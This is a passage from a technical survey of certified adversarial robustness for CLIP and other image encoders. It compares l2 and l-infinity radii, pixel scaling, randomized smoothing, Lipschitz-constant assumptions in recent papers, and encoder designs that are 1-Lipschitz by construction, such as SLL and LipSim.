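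Weng and colleagues estimated l2 and l-infinity CLEVER scores for the same images and randomly chosen rival classes, which gives a rough idea of where real networks fall. Dividing the average l2 score by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the l-infinity value that conversion would have produced. In the table, MLP is a small fully connected network and CNN is a small convolutional one.

| Network | Average l2 score | l2 score / √d | Average l-infinity score | Direct / converted |
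|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 1.432 | 0.051 | 0.072 | 1.4 |
| CNN on MNIST | 1.227 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 2.0 |
| MLP on CIFAR-10 | 0.597 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 1.3 |
| CNN on CIFAR-10 | 0.146 | 0.0026 | 0.005 | 1.9 |
| MobileNet on ImageNet | 0.439 | 0.0011 | 0.002 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.299 | 0.00077 | 0.002 | 2.6 |

The ratios run from 1.3 to 2.6, closer to the dense case than to the sparse one. They are only a rough guide because the scores are sampled estimates, the two scores in each pair come from differently shaped regions around the image, and rounding alone could put the ResNet-50 ratio anywhere from 1.9 to 3.2. None of the networks is a CLIP encoder, but if CLIP behaved like ResNet-50, a direct analysis of the running example would give about 0.15/255, still well below one level.

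The density of the gradient matters for smoothed classifiers too. The l-infinity certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the classifier's slope towards a corner of the cube. That slope is at most $\|\nabla\|_1/\sqrt{d}$, whereas the l2 certificate must allow for a slope of $\|\nabla\|_2$. For a Gaussian-like gradient, the first bound is about 80% of the second, so the benefit is again modest unless the gradient is sparse.

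Most work on smoothing simply converts l2 guarantees into l-infinity guarantees. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the l-infinity radius as the l2 radius divided by $\sqrt{d}$. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) instead requires an l2 radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ to cover an l-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, and notes that the result is a lower bound on certified accuracy.

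On CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, certifying l-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 requires l2 radii of 0.43 and 1.74. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) compares smoothing results converted from l2 with those of networks designed for l-infinity. The section on Lipschitz encoders describes these networks.

| l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, best converted smoothing result | Certified accuracy, network designed for l-infinity |
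|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.6% | 54.1% |
| 8/255 | 25.2% | 40.1% |

Smoothing comes out ahead at the smaller budget despite the conversion, but falls 15 points behind at the larger one. The models also differ in architecture and training, so not all of that difference comes from the change of norm. These results are for images of 32 by 32 pixels. At CLIP's resolution, the l2 radius of 1.74 that covers an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would cover only 1.1/255.

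### Pixel scales

A radius also depends on the units of the pixels, but the factor $\sqrt{d}$ stays the same as long as every value uses the same scale. The table gives the size, on four common scales, of a one-level increase in every value of a 224 by 224 image.

| Pixel scale | l-infinity norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 1.52 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 3.04 |
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 388 |
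| Standardised for CLIP | 0.015 | 5.67 |

Switching between the first three scales multiplies every radius by a fixed number. Standardisation multiplies pixel changes by up to 3.83, depending on the colour channel, so a standardised radius of $R$ guarantees only a radius of $R/3.83$ on the 0-to-1 scale, in either norm. For example, a standardised l2 radius of 0.5 becomes 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale, which converts to an l-infinity radius of 0.086/255.

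Anyone comparing two published radii first needs to check whether each paper adds its perturbations before or after standardisation. For the same encoder and the same proof, the reported radius is almost four times as large if they are added after.

### Enlarging and shrinking images

CLIP's preprocessing resizes every image to the encoder's input size, so a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image reaches the encoder at 224 by 224 pixels. The simplest way to enlarge it is to repeat each pixel in a 7 by 7 block, so every change to an original value appears 49 times. This multiplies the l2 norm of the overall change by 7, the square root of 49, but leaves the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any value, the same.

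An l2 radius of 0.5 at 224 by 224 therefore corresponds to a radius of 0.071 for the original image. The l-infinity radius is the same at both resolutions, since $0.5/388$ and $0.071/55.4$ are both 0.33/255.

Shrinking an image works the other way. Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels turns a 448 by 448 image into a 224 by 224 one and at least halves the l2 norm of any perturbation. An l2 radius of 0.5 for the small image therefore implies a radius of 1.0 for the large one. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is twice as large at 448 by 448, so dividing by it again gives an l-infinity radius of 0.33/255.

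This matters for an argument that *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* reports from earlier work, that smoothing should scale well to larger images because they tolerate stronger noise, and stronger noise gives a larger l2 radius. The radius does grow, but if the larger image only repeats the pixels of the smaller one, a certificate with seven times the l2 radius covers the same changes to the original picture as before.

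CLIP's code uses bicubic interpolation rather than repetition, so these factors are approximate. Enlarging an image sevenfold still multiplies the l2 norm of a uniform brightness change by 7, so the true l2 factor is at least 7. Bicubic interpolation also gives some neighbouring pixels negative weights. At this enlargement, the absolute weights can add up to about 1.55, so the l-infinity norm of a change can grow by that factor.

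Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) ran into these problems when they certified CLIP in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*. They added the noise after CLIP's preprocessing, so their l2 radii refer to resized and standardised images. They also tried the usual practice of certifying in the native image space, using CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet, and described the result as very limited.

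Different units probably explain part of that gap. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on standardised values corresponds to 0.065 to 0.069 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Noise of 0.25 added to the raw pixels is therefore 3.6 to 3.8 times as strong when it reaches the encoder. Nirala and colleagues find that CLIP's certified accuracy drops considerably as the noise increases, which they expected of a model trained on clean images.

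Nirala and colleagues also compare CLIP with ResNet-101 classifiers on CIFAR-10. The ResNets' radii are measured in the image space, while CLIP's are measured after the images are enlarged to 224 by 224. They note that CLIP's radii would be considerably smaller at 32 by 32. If enlargement multiplies l2 distances by 7 and standardisation multiplies them by up to 3.83, distances grow by a factor of up to 27, and a radius of 0.5 after both steps guarantees only 0.019 on the original image. The comparison therefore favours CLIP, but CLIP was still less robust than the ResNets at about the same accuracy on clean images.

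## Published radii that assume a Lipschitz encoder, read premise by premise

Two papers from 2026 contain theorems that would give a multimodal model a certified radius, given Lipschitz constants for its encoders. One adds a defence to CLIP, and the other trains classifiers for audio and video. Whether either theorem gives a radius for an actual model depends on which function it assumes to be Lipschitz, for which inputs and in which norm, and on whether anyone has proved a value for the constant.

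### A feedback loop around a frozen CLIP

Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting, a defence by Liu and colleagues, leaves CLIP's two encoders frozen and trains small networks that pass information between them. The loop starts with text vectors for a generic template such as "a photo of a dog". One network turns these vectors into extra tokens, which enter the image encoder along with the image's patches. Another turns the resulting image embedding into a shift of the text prompts, and the text encoder computes new text vectors from the shifted prompts. The loop can then repeat with the new text vectors, but by default it runs only once.

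Write $G$ for the map from an image embedding to text vectors, and $H_x$ for the map from text vectors back to an embedding of image $x$. One round of the loop is $T_x(z) = H_x(G(z))$. The stability theorem, Theorem 3.2 in the paper, makes two assumptions:

- One round brings any two embeddings closer together, so that $\|T_x(z_1) - T_x(z_2)\|_2 \le q\,\|z_1 - z_2\|_2$ for some $q$ below 1.
- With the text vectors held fixed, a perturbation $\delta$ of the image moves the output of $H_x$ by at most $L_x\|\delta\|$.

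It concludes that the embedding $z^\star$ on which the loop settles satisfies

$$\|z^\star(x+\delta) - z^\star(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|.$$

The bound follows from comparing the loop's run on the clean image with its run on the perturbed one. Both runs start from the same text vectors, so their first embeddings are at most $L_x\|\delta\|$ apart. Each later round multiplies that distance by at most $q$, and the difference between the two images adds at most $L_x\|\delta\|$. The distance therefore never exceeds $L_x\|\delta\|(1 + q + q^2 + \dots)$, which equals the bound in the theorem. Liu and colleagues prove the result for the settled embeddings, but this argument gives the same bound after any number of rounds, including the single round they use.

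Their margin lemma, Lemma H.1, adds that a margin of $\gamma$ tolerates any embedding movement up to $\gamma/2$. Liu and colleagues note that the two results together give a sufficient condition for an unchanged prediction. They don't write out the radius, but it follows directly:

$$r = \frac{\gamma\,(1-q)}{2L_x}.$$

With the running example's margin of 0.06 and their estimate of about $10^{-4}$ for $q$, the radius is $0.03/L_x$. Setting $q$ to 0 gives almost exactly the same radius. A stable loop can therefore avoid shrinking the radius but cannot enlarge it, and for a given margin the radius depends almost entirely on $L_x$.

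### The missing constant and the unnamed norm

Liu and colleagues do not report a value for $L_x$, the Lipschitz constant of CLIP's frozen image encoder with a few extra tokens in its input, measured after the output is scaled to length 1. The encoder is still a vision transformer trained without any constraint, so proving a small constant is as hard as it is for ordinary CLIP. The extra tokens might make the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, but that would also need a proof.

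The theorem also doesn't name the norm of $\delta$. The proof works for any norm as long as $L_x$ uses the same one, but the meaning of a numerical radius depends on the norm. The table gives the running example's radius, converted to l-infinity, under the two most likely readings.

| Value of L_x | l-infinity radius if L_x is for l-infinity inputs | l-infinity radius if L_x is for l2 inputs |
|---|---|---|
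| 1 | 7.65/255 | 0.020/255 |
| 20 | 0.38/255 | 0.0010/255 |

The experiments use l-infinity attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. For the radius in the running example to cover the smallest budget, $L_x$ would have to be at most 7.65 if input distance is measured in l-infinity, or 0.020 if it is measured in l2.

Liu and colleagues do measure something closely related to $L_x$. On DTD, a benchmark of texture photographs, they compare how far a 100-step attack at 1/255 moves the image embedding in plain CLIP and in the defended model. For most images, the embedding moves less in the defended model, which they interpret as consistent with a smaller local constant around natural images. Dividing each movement by 1/255 would give a lower bound on $L_x$ for that image, and therefore an upper bound on its radius. For example, if an embedding moved by 0.3, $L_x$ would be at least 76, and a margin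 of 0.06 could not give a radius above 0.1/255.

### Gaps that a longer proof could close

The margin lemma keeps the text vectors fixed, but in this defence they depend on the image. An attacker who moves the image embedding also moves the text vectors that the model compares it with. Let $\Delta z$ be the movement of the embedding. The text vectors of classes $y$ and $j$ then move by a combined total of at most $\sqrt{2}\,L_G\|\Delta z\|_2$, where $L_G$ is the Lipschitz constant of $G$. The gap between the two scores can therefore shrink by

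$$\left(2 + \sqrt{2}\,L_G\right)\|\Delta z\|_2$$

instead of $2\|\Delta z\|_2$. With the sampled value of 1.4 for $L_G$, the radius falls to about half, from $0.030/L_x$ to $0.015/L_x$ in the running example. A certificate would need a proved bound on $L_G$ as well.

This correction matters because the loop seems to work mainly through the text. On DTD, one round raised accuracy from 38.5% to 54.5% but moved the image embedding by less than three millionths on average, so almost all of the improvement must have come from the new text vectors, which the lemma treats as constants.

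Liu and colleagues support $q < 1$ with ratios between successive embeddings in the same run, all of which are below 1. The theorem compares runs on two different images, so $q$ has to hold between an embedding from the clean run and one from the perturbed run. The paper defines the set of reachable embeddings from the clean run alone, but its proof also treats the perturbed loop as a contraction on that set, which is an additional assumption. Proving $q < 1$ on a region that contains the runs of all permitted perturbations would close the gap.

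Liu and colleagues also argue that $q$ is below 1 because they estimate the product of the two steps' constants at $1.46 \times 10^{-4}$. But their average estimates for the separate steps on clean images are 1.39 and 1.03. A constant that covers every run must be at least as large as the average for its step, so the product of the two constants is at least 1.44, which is too large to show a contraction.

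A third measurement is hard to interpret because the distances involved are close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. If $q$ were $10^{-4}$, one round should bring an embedding about 10,000 times closer to where it settles. In the DTD runs, the average distance only halves, from $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8.9 \times 10^{-7}$, but the embeddings may have been as close as the computer could represent.

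### The system under attack is larger than the system in the theorem

The stability theorem covers one image going through one loop, but the model that Liu and colleagues evaluate runs the loop on 32 randomly altered copies of the image. It then combines the scores, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings agree with the others.

Much of the measured robustness comes from these copies. Against a 100-step attack at 4/255 on DTD, accuracy is 10.26% with one copy, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four, and it stays near 47% up to 32 copies. A radius for the whole system would have to account for how each alteration changes the perturbation, the random choice of alterations, and the weights, which also depend on the image.

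Random copies also make attacks harder to run properly, since an attack computed from one draw's gradient may fail on the next draw. Liu and colleagues therefore test an attack that averages its gradient over four draws. The table shows results for models they adapted to each benchmark with 16 training images per class. Both attacks take 100 steps with an l-infinity budget of 1/255.

| Benchmark | Accuracy under the standard attack | Accuracy when the attack averages four draws |
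|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 92.01% | 60.37% |
| DTD | 57.57% | 19.28% |

On the cat and dog benchmark, more restarts also lower accuracy, from 85.2% when the attacker gets one attempt to 54.9% with eight. The defence still does better than R-TPT, the competing method in the averaged-gradient test. But these results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the theorem gives no lower bound.

Liu and colleagues describe their measurements as local evidence and "not a global Lipschitz certificate". They use the theorem to explain why it is safe to repeat the loop, and an unknown $L_x$ does not weaken that explanation. Repeated rounds could multiply the effect of a perturbation by up to ten if $q$ were 0.9, but they add almost nothing if $q$ is close to 0, however many there are. The theorem thus shows that $q$ determines whether feedback is dangerous, which is useful to know when designing such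 a loop.

### One constant for each encoder

*SAGG* (Wentao Zhang, Yutong Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as the sound and picture of a video. Its method, Sample-Adaptive Gradient Gating, is designed for training data in which some samples have a noisy or missing input. At each training step, it excludes samples whose features have an unusual length. Each kind of input has its own encoder, and a linear classifier combines the encoders' outputs. CLIP with fixed prompts has the same form, an encoder followed by a linear score for each class, though the paper's models are not CLIP models.

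The paper's robustness theorem assumes that encoder $u$ has Lipschitz constant $\ell^u$. Let $W^u$ be the part of the classifier's weight matrix that multiplies that encoder's output, and let $L^u = \|W^u\|\,\ell^u$, where $\|W^u\|$ is the spectral norm. If $\delta^u$ is the perturbation of input $u$, no class score can change by more than

$$\sum_u L^u\|\delta^u\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_u (L^u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_u \|\delta^u\|^2},$$

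by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The margin can therefore shrink by up to twice this amount. If the attacker can perturb each of $M$ inputs by up to $r$, the second square root is $r\sqrt{M}$, and the prediction is safe up to

$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{2\sqrt{M\sum_u (L^u)^2}}.$$

If only input $v$ changes, the radius is $\text{margin}/(2L^v)$.

The formula is valid but can give a smaller radius than the one that can be proved. When every perturbation has the same size $r$, the left-hand sum is $r\sum_u L^u$, so $\text{margin}/(2\sum_u L^u)$ is also a proved radius. For a margin of 2 and constants of 10 and 1, this gives 0.091 instead of 0.070. The two radii are equal when all the constants are equal.

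The loss would be larger with CLIP. The theorem uses the spectral norm of the classifier's matrix, but the proof requires only the length of each row, which is 1 for CLIP's text vectors. In the earlier example with 100 classes, the spectral norm is 8.7. With an encoder constant of 1, using the spectral norm would give the running example a radius of 0.0035, compared with 0.030 from the row lengths and 0.085 from the distances between text vectors.

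### Estimated constants reported as a certified radius

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Wentao Zhang and colleagues put numbers into their formula. They use Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips in 31 action categories, with a ResNet-18 as the encoder for each input. GMML, in the table, is the strongest earlier method they compare with. Plain concatenation joins the encoders' outputs without special treatment of bad samples.

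| | Plain concatenation | GMML | SAGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average "certified radius" | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.185 |
| Average margin | 1.82 | 2.41 | 2.67 |
| Audio constant | 8.74 | 6.52 | 4.83 |
| Visual constant | 6.31 | 5.18 | 4.26 |

The constants come from power iteration on the encoders' Jacobians. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the encoder stretches most. The estimates approach the slope at one input from below, so they are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants, and the radii calculated from them are not certified.

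After training, a standard ResNet-18 has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The product of its layer bounds would be valid in the formula, but probably far too large to be useful.

The radii also can't be reproduced from the printed numbers, because the formula needs the norms of the classifier's weights, which the paper leaves out. Setting those norms to 1 and using the averages from the table gives 0.147 for SAGG, 0.102 for GMML and 0.060 for plain concatenation. Classifier norms below 1 could explain the difference from the published radii, as could calculating a radius for each sample and then averaging.

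The comparison between methods is more informative than the radii. SAGG's reported radius is 47% larger than GMML's. Based on the averages in the table, SAGG's larger margin increases the radius by about 11% and its smaller slopes increase it by about 29%. This is reasonable evidence that the SAGG encoders' outputs change less steeply near the validation samples. Wentao Zhang and colleagues had suggested that leaving out corrupted samples might have this effect. They present the theorem as a framework for evaluating models, not as a guarantee that their training provides.

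The tests of SAGG include no adversarial attacks, so they could not expose an error in the reported radius. They add random noise with a variance of 2 or remove one input. On a 224 by 224 colour frame, such noise would have an l2 length of about 549, roughly 3,000 times the reported radius if both use the same units. SAGG's 76.38% accuracy when half the samples have noisy pictures is a useful result about corrupted data, but the noise is far larger than the perturbations the theorem covers.

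### An encoder whose constant is known in advance

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, divide by a Lipschitz constant that they have actually proved. They split a network into an encoder and a classifier, add random noise to the encoder's output, and let the classifier vote over many noisy copies. Randomized smoothing then gives an l2 radius $R_z$ within which the encoder's output can move without changing the vote. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the image can move by

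$$r = \frac{R_z}{L}.$$

The theorem states the Lipschitz constant as the classifier's, but the proof correctly uses the encoder's. The classifier doesn't need to be Lipschitz, because smoothing works for any classifier.

The encoder's design gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its convolutions are orthogonal, so they preserve the l2 length of their input. In place of ReLU, it uses GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups in ascending order. Sorting cannot move two vectors further apart, though it can bring them together. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (1, 2). Each skip connection takes a weighted average of its two branches instead of adding them, so it cannot increase distances either. The bound therefore holds for all inputs and does not need to be estimated.

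The Lipschitz constant does not have to be 1. An encoder with a proved constant of 5 would give the same input radii if its latent radii were five times as large. But the constant must be an upper bound, and ensuring this lowers accuracy. The table shows how Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results change as they make more of a ResNet-18 orthogonal. The smoothed results use noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the first row is ordinary smoothing of the input image.

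| Fraction made orthogonal | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy after smoothing | Average certified radius | Seconds to certify an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.15% | 80.78% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| 5/18 | 91.26% | 79.70% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
| 9/18 | 86.92% | 77.56% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| 13/18 | 79.40% | 71.32% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

Certification gets faster because the noisy copies pass through only the second part of the network. On ImageNet, making 16/34 of a WideResNet orthogonal cuts the time per image from about 91 seconds to 47. At a noise level of 1.0, the average radius falls from 2.123 to 1.854. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are hard to train, partly because they cannot use batch normalisation, and that the constraint limits what the encoder can express.

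These radii hold with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, since the votes come from random samples, but the step from embedding to pixels is proved. The method would not work with an ordinary CLIP encoder as the first half. Smoothing its embeddings would give a correct $R_z$, but dividing by L would again require a value of L, which nobody has for that encoder.

### Certificates for movements in embedding space

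A certificate for CLIP can avoid using the encoder's Lipschitz constant if it makes no claim about pixels. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies predictions against changes in meaning, such as a dumpling becoming more triangular.

They describe the change with a pair of prompts, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". The two text vectors span a plane. Yang and colleagues split the image embedding into a part in this plane and a part at right angles to it, then rotate the first part towards the target prompt and leave the second alone. If $\varphi$ is the angle of the rotated part, the gap between any two class scores has the form

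$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where A, B and C depend on the image embedding and text vectors. Solving $m(\varphi) = 0$ for every pair of classes gives the exact angles at which the prediction can change. In one example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to the target and then becomes "samosa".

The result is exact for points on this path, but the embedding of a real image of a more triangular gyoza may not lie on it. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that matching image and text embeddings lie within some tolerance $\delta$ of each other. They prove that every embedding within $\delta$ of a point on the path gets the same prediction as that point if the gap exceeds $\delta$ times the distance between the two text vectors. This is the geometric half of a Lipschitz certificate, with the tolerance in place of $L\|\delta\|_2$.

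The user chooses the tolerance. Yang and colleagues do not estimate it, because that would require extra annotation and calibration, and instead report results for a range of values. They acknowledge that the bound can become conservative when image and text embeddings are far apart. For instance, if a matching image and caption had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the tolerance would have to be at least 1.18. With text vectors 0.707 apart, the gap would then have to exceed 0.84, but it cannot exceed 0.707, so no prediction could be certified.

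The link to images is therefore empirical. Yang and colleagues fit a second path to the embeddings of real or generated image sequences and compare the fraction of each path on which the original prediction stays the same. For colour changes in photographs of cars, the two fractions differ by 11.3 percentage points on average when text specifies the target, and by 32.8 points for a method that blends two images. For viewpoint changes in aircraft photographs, the differences are 26.8 points with text and 31.9 with blending.

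A Lipschitz constant L for the encoder could turn this certificate into a statement about pixels. If L were 20, a pixel perturbation of l2 length up to 0.0025 would move the embedding by at most 0.05, which a tolerance of 0.05 at the start of the path would cover. Without L, the certificate doesn't rule out an attack that changes the prediction by altering pixels invisibly, because the attack can move the embedding well outside the tolerance.

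### A bound on average error

Some theoretical guarantees for CLIP defences don't concern a radius. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) present ADAPT, which trains text prompts to resist attacks. They find that as ordinary adversarial prompt training continues, robustness to attacks on classes absent from training gets worse. ADAPT trains decoy prompts to pick up shortcuts that work only for the training classes, and pushes the prompt it will actually use in a direction orthogonal to them.

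Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as a bound on test error for unseen classes. Such a bound limits error over a population of images, so even a tight one would not give a safe distance around a particular image. Prompt training can enlarge a Lipschitz radius by increasing the margin or changing the distances between text vectors, but it cannot reduce how fast a fixed image encoder's output changes with the pixels.

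### The certificates compared

The table compares the four certificates that concern individual predictions.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wentao Zhang and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Frozen CLIP inside a trained loop | ResNet-18 encoders for each input | Partly orthogonal ResNets | CLIP |
| What has to be Lipschitz | The image step, in the pixels, and the loop | Every encoder | The encoder before the noise | Nothing |
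| Inputs covered | Permitted perturbations and the text vectors the loop can reach | All inputs | All inputs | Embeddings near a chosen path |
| Norm of the perturbation | Not named | l2, from the way they estimate the constants | l2 | l2, in embedding space |
| Value of the encoder's constant | None | 4.83 for audio, 4.26 for pictures | 1 | Not needed |
| Proved upper bound? | No | No | Yes, by design | Does not apply |
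| Experiments | l-infinity attacks from 1/255 to 4/255 | Random noise and missing inputs | Certified l2 radii | Image sequences that change in meaning |
| Proved pixel radius | None | None | Yes, with high statistical confidence | None |

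## Encoders built to satisfy the assumption

Zeng and colleagues could divide by their encoder's Lipschitz constant because they had fixed it before training. Most networks of this kind are designed to have a constant of 1. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. The product of the layers' constants, which was too large to be useful for a vision transformer, is then 1. The constraint lowers accuracy on clean images, and it rules out standard attention, whose slope grows with the size of its inputs.

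### Layers that never increase a distance

The simplest method is spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. Implementations usually estimate that norm with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so the normalised layer can have a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. If every estimate in a 27-layer network were 2% too low, the network's constant could be as high as 1.73, and its certified radii could be 73% too large. Brau and colleagues point out that Gram iteration avoids this problem because it bounds the norm from above.

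Certification code can contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found flaws in the reference code for Leino and colleagues' classifier. In one demonstration, a model counted as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share.

Spectral normalisation also controls only the direction that a matrix stretches most. If each of ten layers preserves lengths in one direction but shrinks them tenfold in another, a difference between two images in the second direction becomes ten billion times smaller, and the network can hardly use it to tell them apart. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector.

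A penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|$ during training pulls a matrix towards orthogonality, but it usually ends up only nearly orthogonal, so the bound is not strict. A stricter method lets training adjust an unrestricted square matrix $\theta$ and computes the layer's weights as

$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top),$$

which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. If $\theta$ is a 2 by 2 matrix with $q$ in the top right corner and $r$ in the bottom left, $W$ is a rotation by $r - q$ radians. Convolutions need more work because each one corresponds to a very large matrix. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer has a constant of at most 1 exactly when all these small matrices do.

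The activation function matters too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it loses information by setting negative values to zero. Suppose a network has to compute $|x|$ using only layers with a constant of at most 1. The first layer can output $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$. After ReLU, the next layer can output at most $|x|/2$. GroupSort, the sorting activation in Zeng and colleagues' encoder, keeps both values, so the next layer can recover $|x|$ exactly.

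Brau and colleagues review proofs that suitably constrained GroupSort networks, and residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, can approximate any function with that constant. Those proofs cover functions with a single output. Whether they extend to functions with many outputs, such as an image encoder, is an open question.

### A residual layer with a constant of 1

An ordinary residual connection has a bound of 1 plus the constant of the part it bypasses. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, keeps the connection but has a constant of at most 1:

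$$\phi(x) = x - 2W T^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x + b), \qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU and T is a diagonal matrix. The full version also includes learned scaling factors in T. To see why the layer cannot increase a distance, let the input change by $\Delta x$ and the ReLU outputs by $\Delta h$. The squared length of the change in the layer's output is

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\,\Delta h^\top T^{-1} W^\top \Delta x + 4\,\Delta h^\top T^{-1} W^\top W\, T^{-1} \Delta h.$$

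A ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input, by at most the same amount, so the second term subtracts at least $4\,\Delta h^\top T^{-1}\Delta h$. The entries of $T$ are large enough that $T - W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the third term adds at most $4\,\Delta h^\top T^{-1}\Delta h$. The total therefore never exceeds $\|\Delta x\|^2$.

This uses the same inequality for ReLU as LipSDP, the semidefinite programming method for bounding the Lipschitz constants of existing networks, but a formula gives a valid $T$ for any $W$, so no solver is needed. With one input, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is $-|x|$.

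### Training for large margins

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have certified radii close to zero, because a prediction can be correct by only a tiny margin. Ordinary training often does little to increase this margin. With CLIP's logit scale of 100 and two classes, a cosine gap of 0.06 reduces the cross-entropy loss to 0.0025. Doubling the gap would double the radius but lower the loss by at most 0.0025.

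Designers therefore put the desired radius $\varepsilon$ into the loss. One method subtracts $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before calculating the cross-entropy. For a radius of 0.5 and L = 1, the correct class's score must exceed every other score by more than 0.707 to remain the highest after the subtraction. Hinge losses similarly penalise any margin below a threshold. Brau and colleagues also describe a loss that reduces the reward for images whose margins are already large, so training concentrates on the others.

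A classification margin indicates little about robustness without the Lipschitz constant. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

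### A penalty in place of a proof

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) adds a penalty to the loss rather than constraining the layers. Its main classifier compares an image's embedding with the embedding of one example image, or prototype, per class. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, a radius of $\varepsilon$ for the embedding becomes $\varepsilon/L$ for the image, as in Zeng and colleagues' certificate.

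During training, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each image and penalise the encoder if the embedding moves more than 0.032 times as far as the image. The trained encoders still exceed this limit on 25% of sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. The average ratio of embedding movement to image movement is 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues state that $\varepsilon/L$ is not a certified radius here, since 0.032 is only the target.

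The average ratio also hides how steep the encoder can be. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and random noise is almost at right angles to the direction that the encoder stretches most. The embedding has 64 coordinates, so at most 64 independent directions affect it to first order. If the encoder is roughly linear over the distance covered by the noise, an average ratio of 0.081 implies a typical slope in the steepest direction of at least

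$$0.081 \times \sqrt{3072/64} \approx 0.56,$$

more than 17 times the target. The same calculation gives at least 0.20 for MNIST, about six times the target, even though the average ratio there is below 0.032.

The penalty improves empirical robustness on MNIST. At an l-infinity budget of 0.20, the penalised prototype classifier keeps about 53% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while all the unpenalised models fall almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, the smallest successful l2 perturbations found by an attack average 0.194 in length with or without the penalty. The penalty lowers the clean accuracy of a linear classifier by 2.66 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.01 on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

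### LipSim and the DreamSim ensemble

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents a 1-Lipschitz encoder that imitates DreamSim, an ensemble that measures how similar two images look. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three vision transformers: CLIP, an open version called OpenCLIP, and DINO, which was trained on images without captions. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine between their joined embeddings.

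Each item in the test dataset, NIGHT, contains a reference image, two variants of it and a human judgement of which variant looks more like the reference. A metric's score is the percentage of items on which it matches the human judgement.

This is the same mathematical problem as zero-shot classification with two classes, except that the embeddings of the variants take the place of text vectors. If $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the reference, $x_1$ the variant that the metric chooses and $x_0$ the other, the certified radius is

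$$r = \frac{\langle f(x),\, f(x_1) - f(x_0)\rangle}{\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2}.$$

It is the earlier formula with L = 1. The certificate covers only changes to the reference, so it does not apply if an attacker can also alter the variants.

LipSim has 20 convolutional SLL layers followed by 7 linear ones. Scaling the output to length 1 would break the Lipschitz bound, because it moves short vectors further apart. LipSim instead projects its output onto the unit ball, which shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves shorter ones unchanged. This never increases the distance between two vectors, and it gives the same result as scaling for any output of length at least 1.

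To make short outputs less likely, the network adds a constant vector before the projection. LipSim abstains if an output is still shorter than 1, which never happened on NIGHT. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot make the other variant win, but might be able to force an abstention by shortening a clean output that is only slightly longer than 1.

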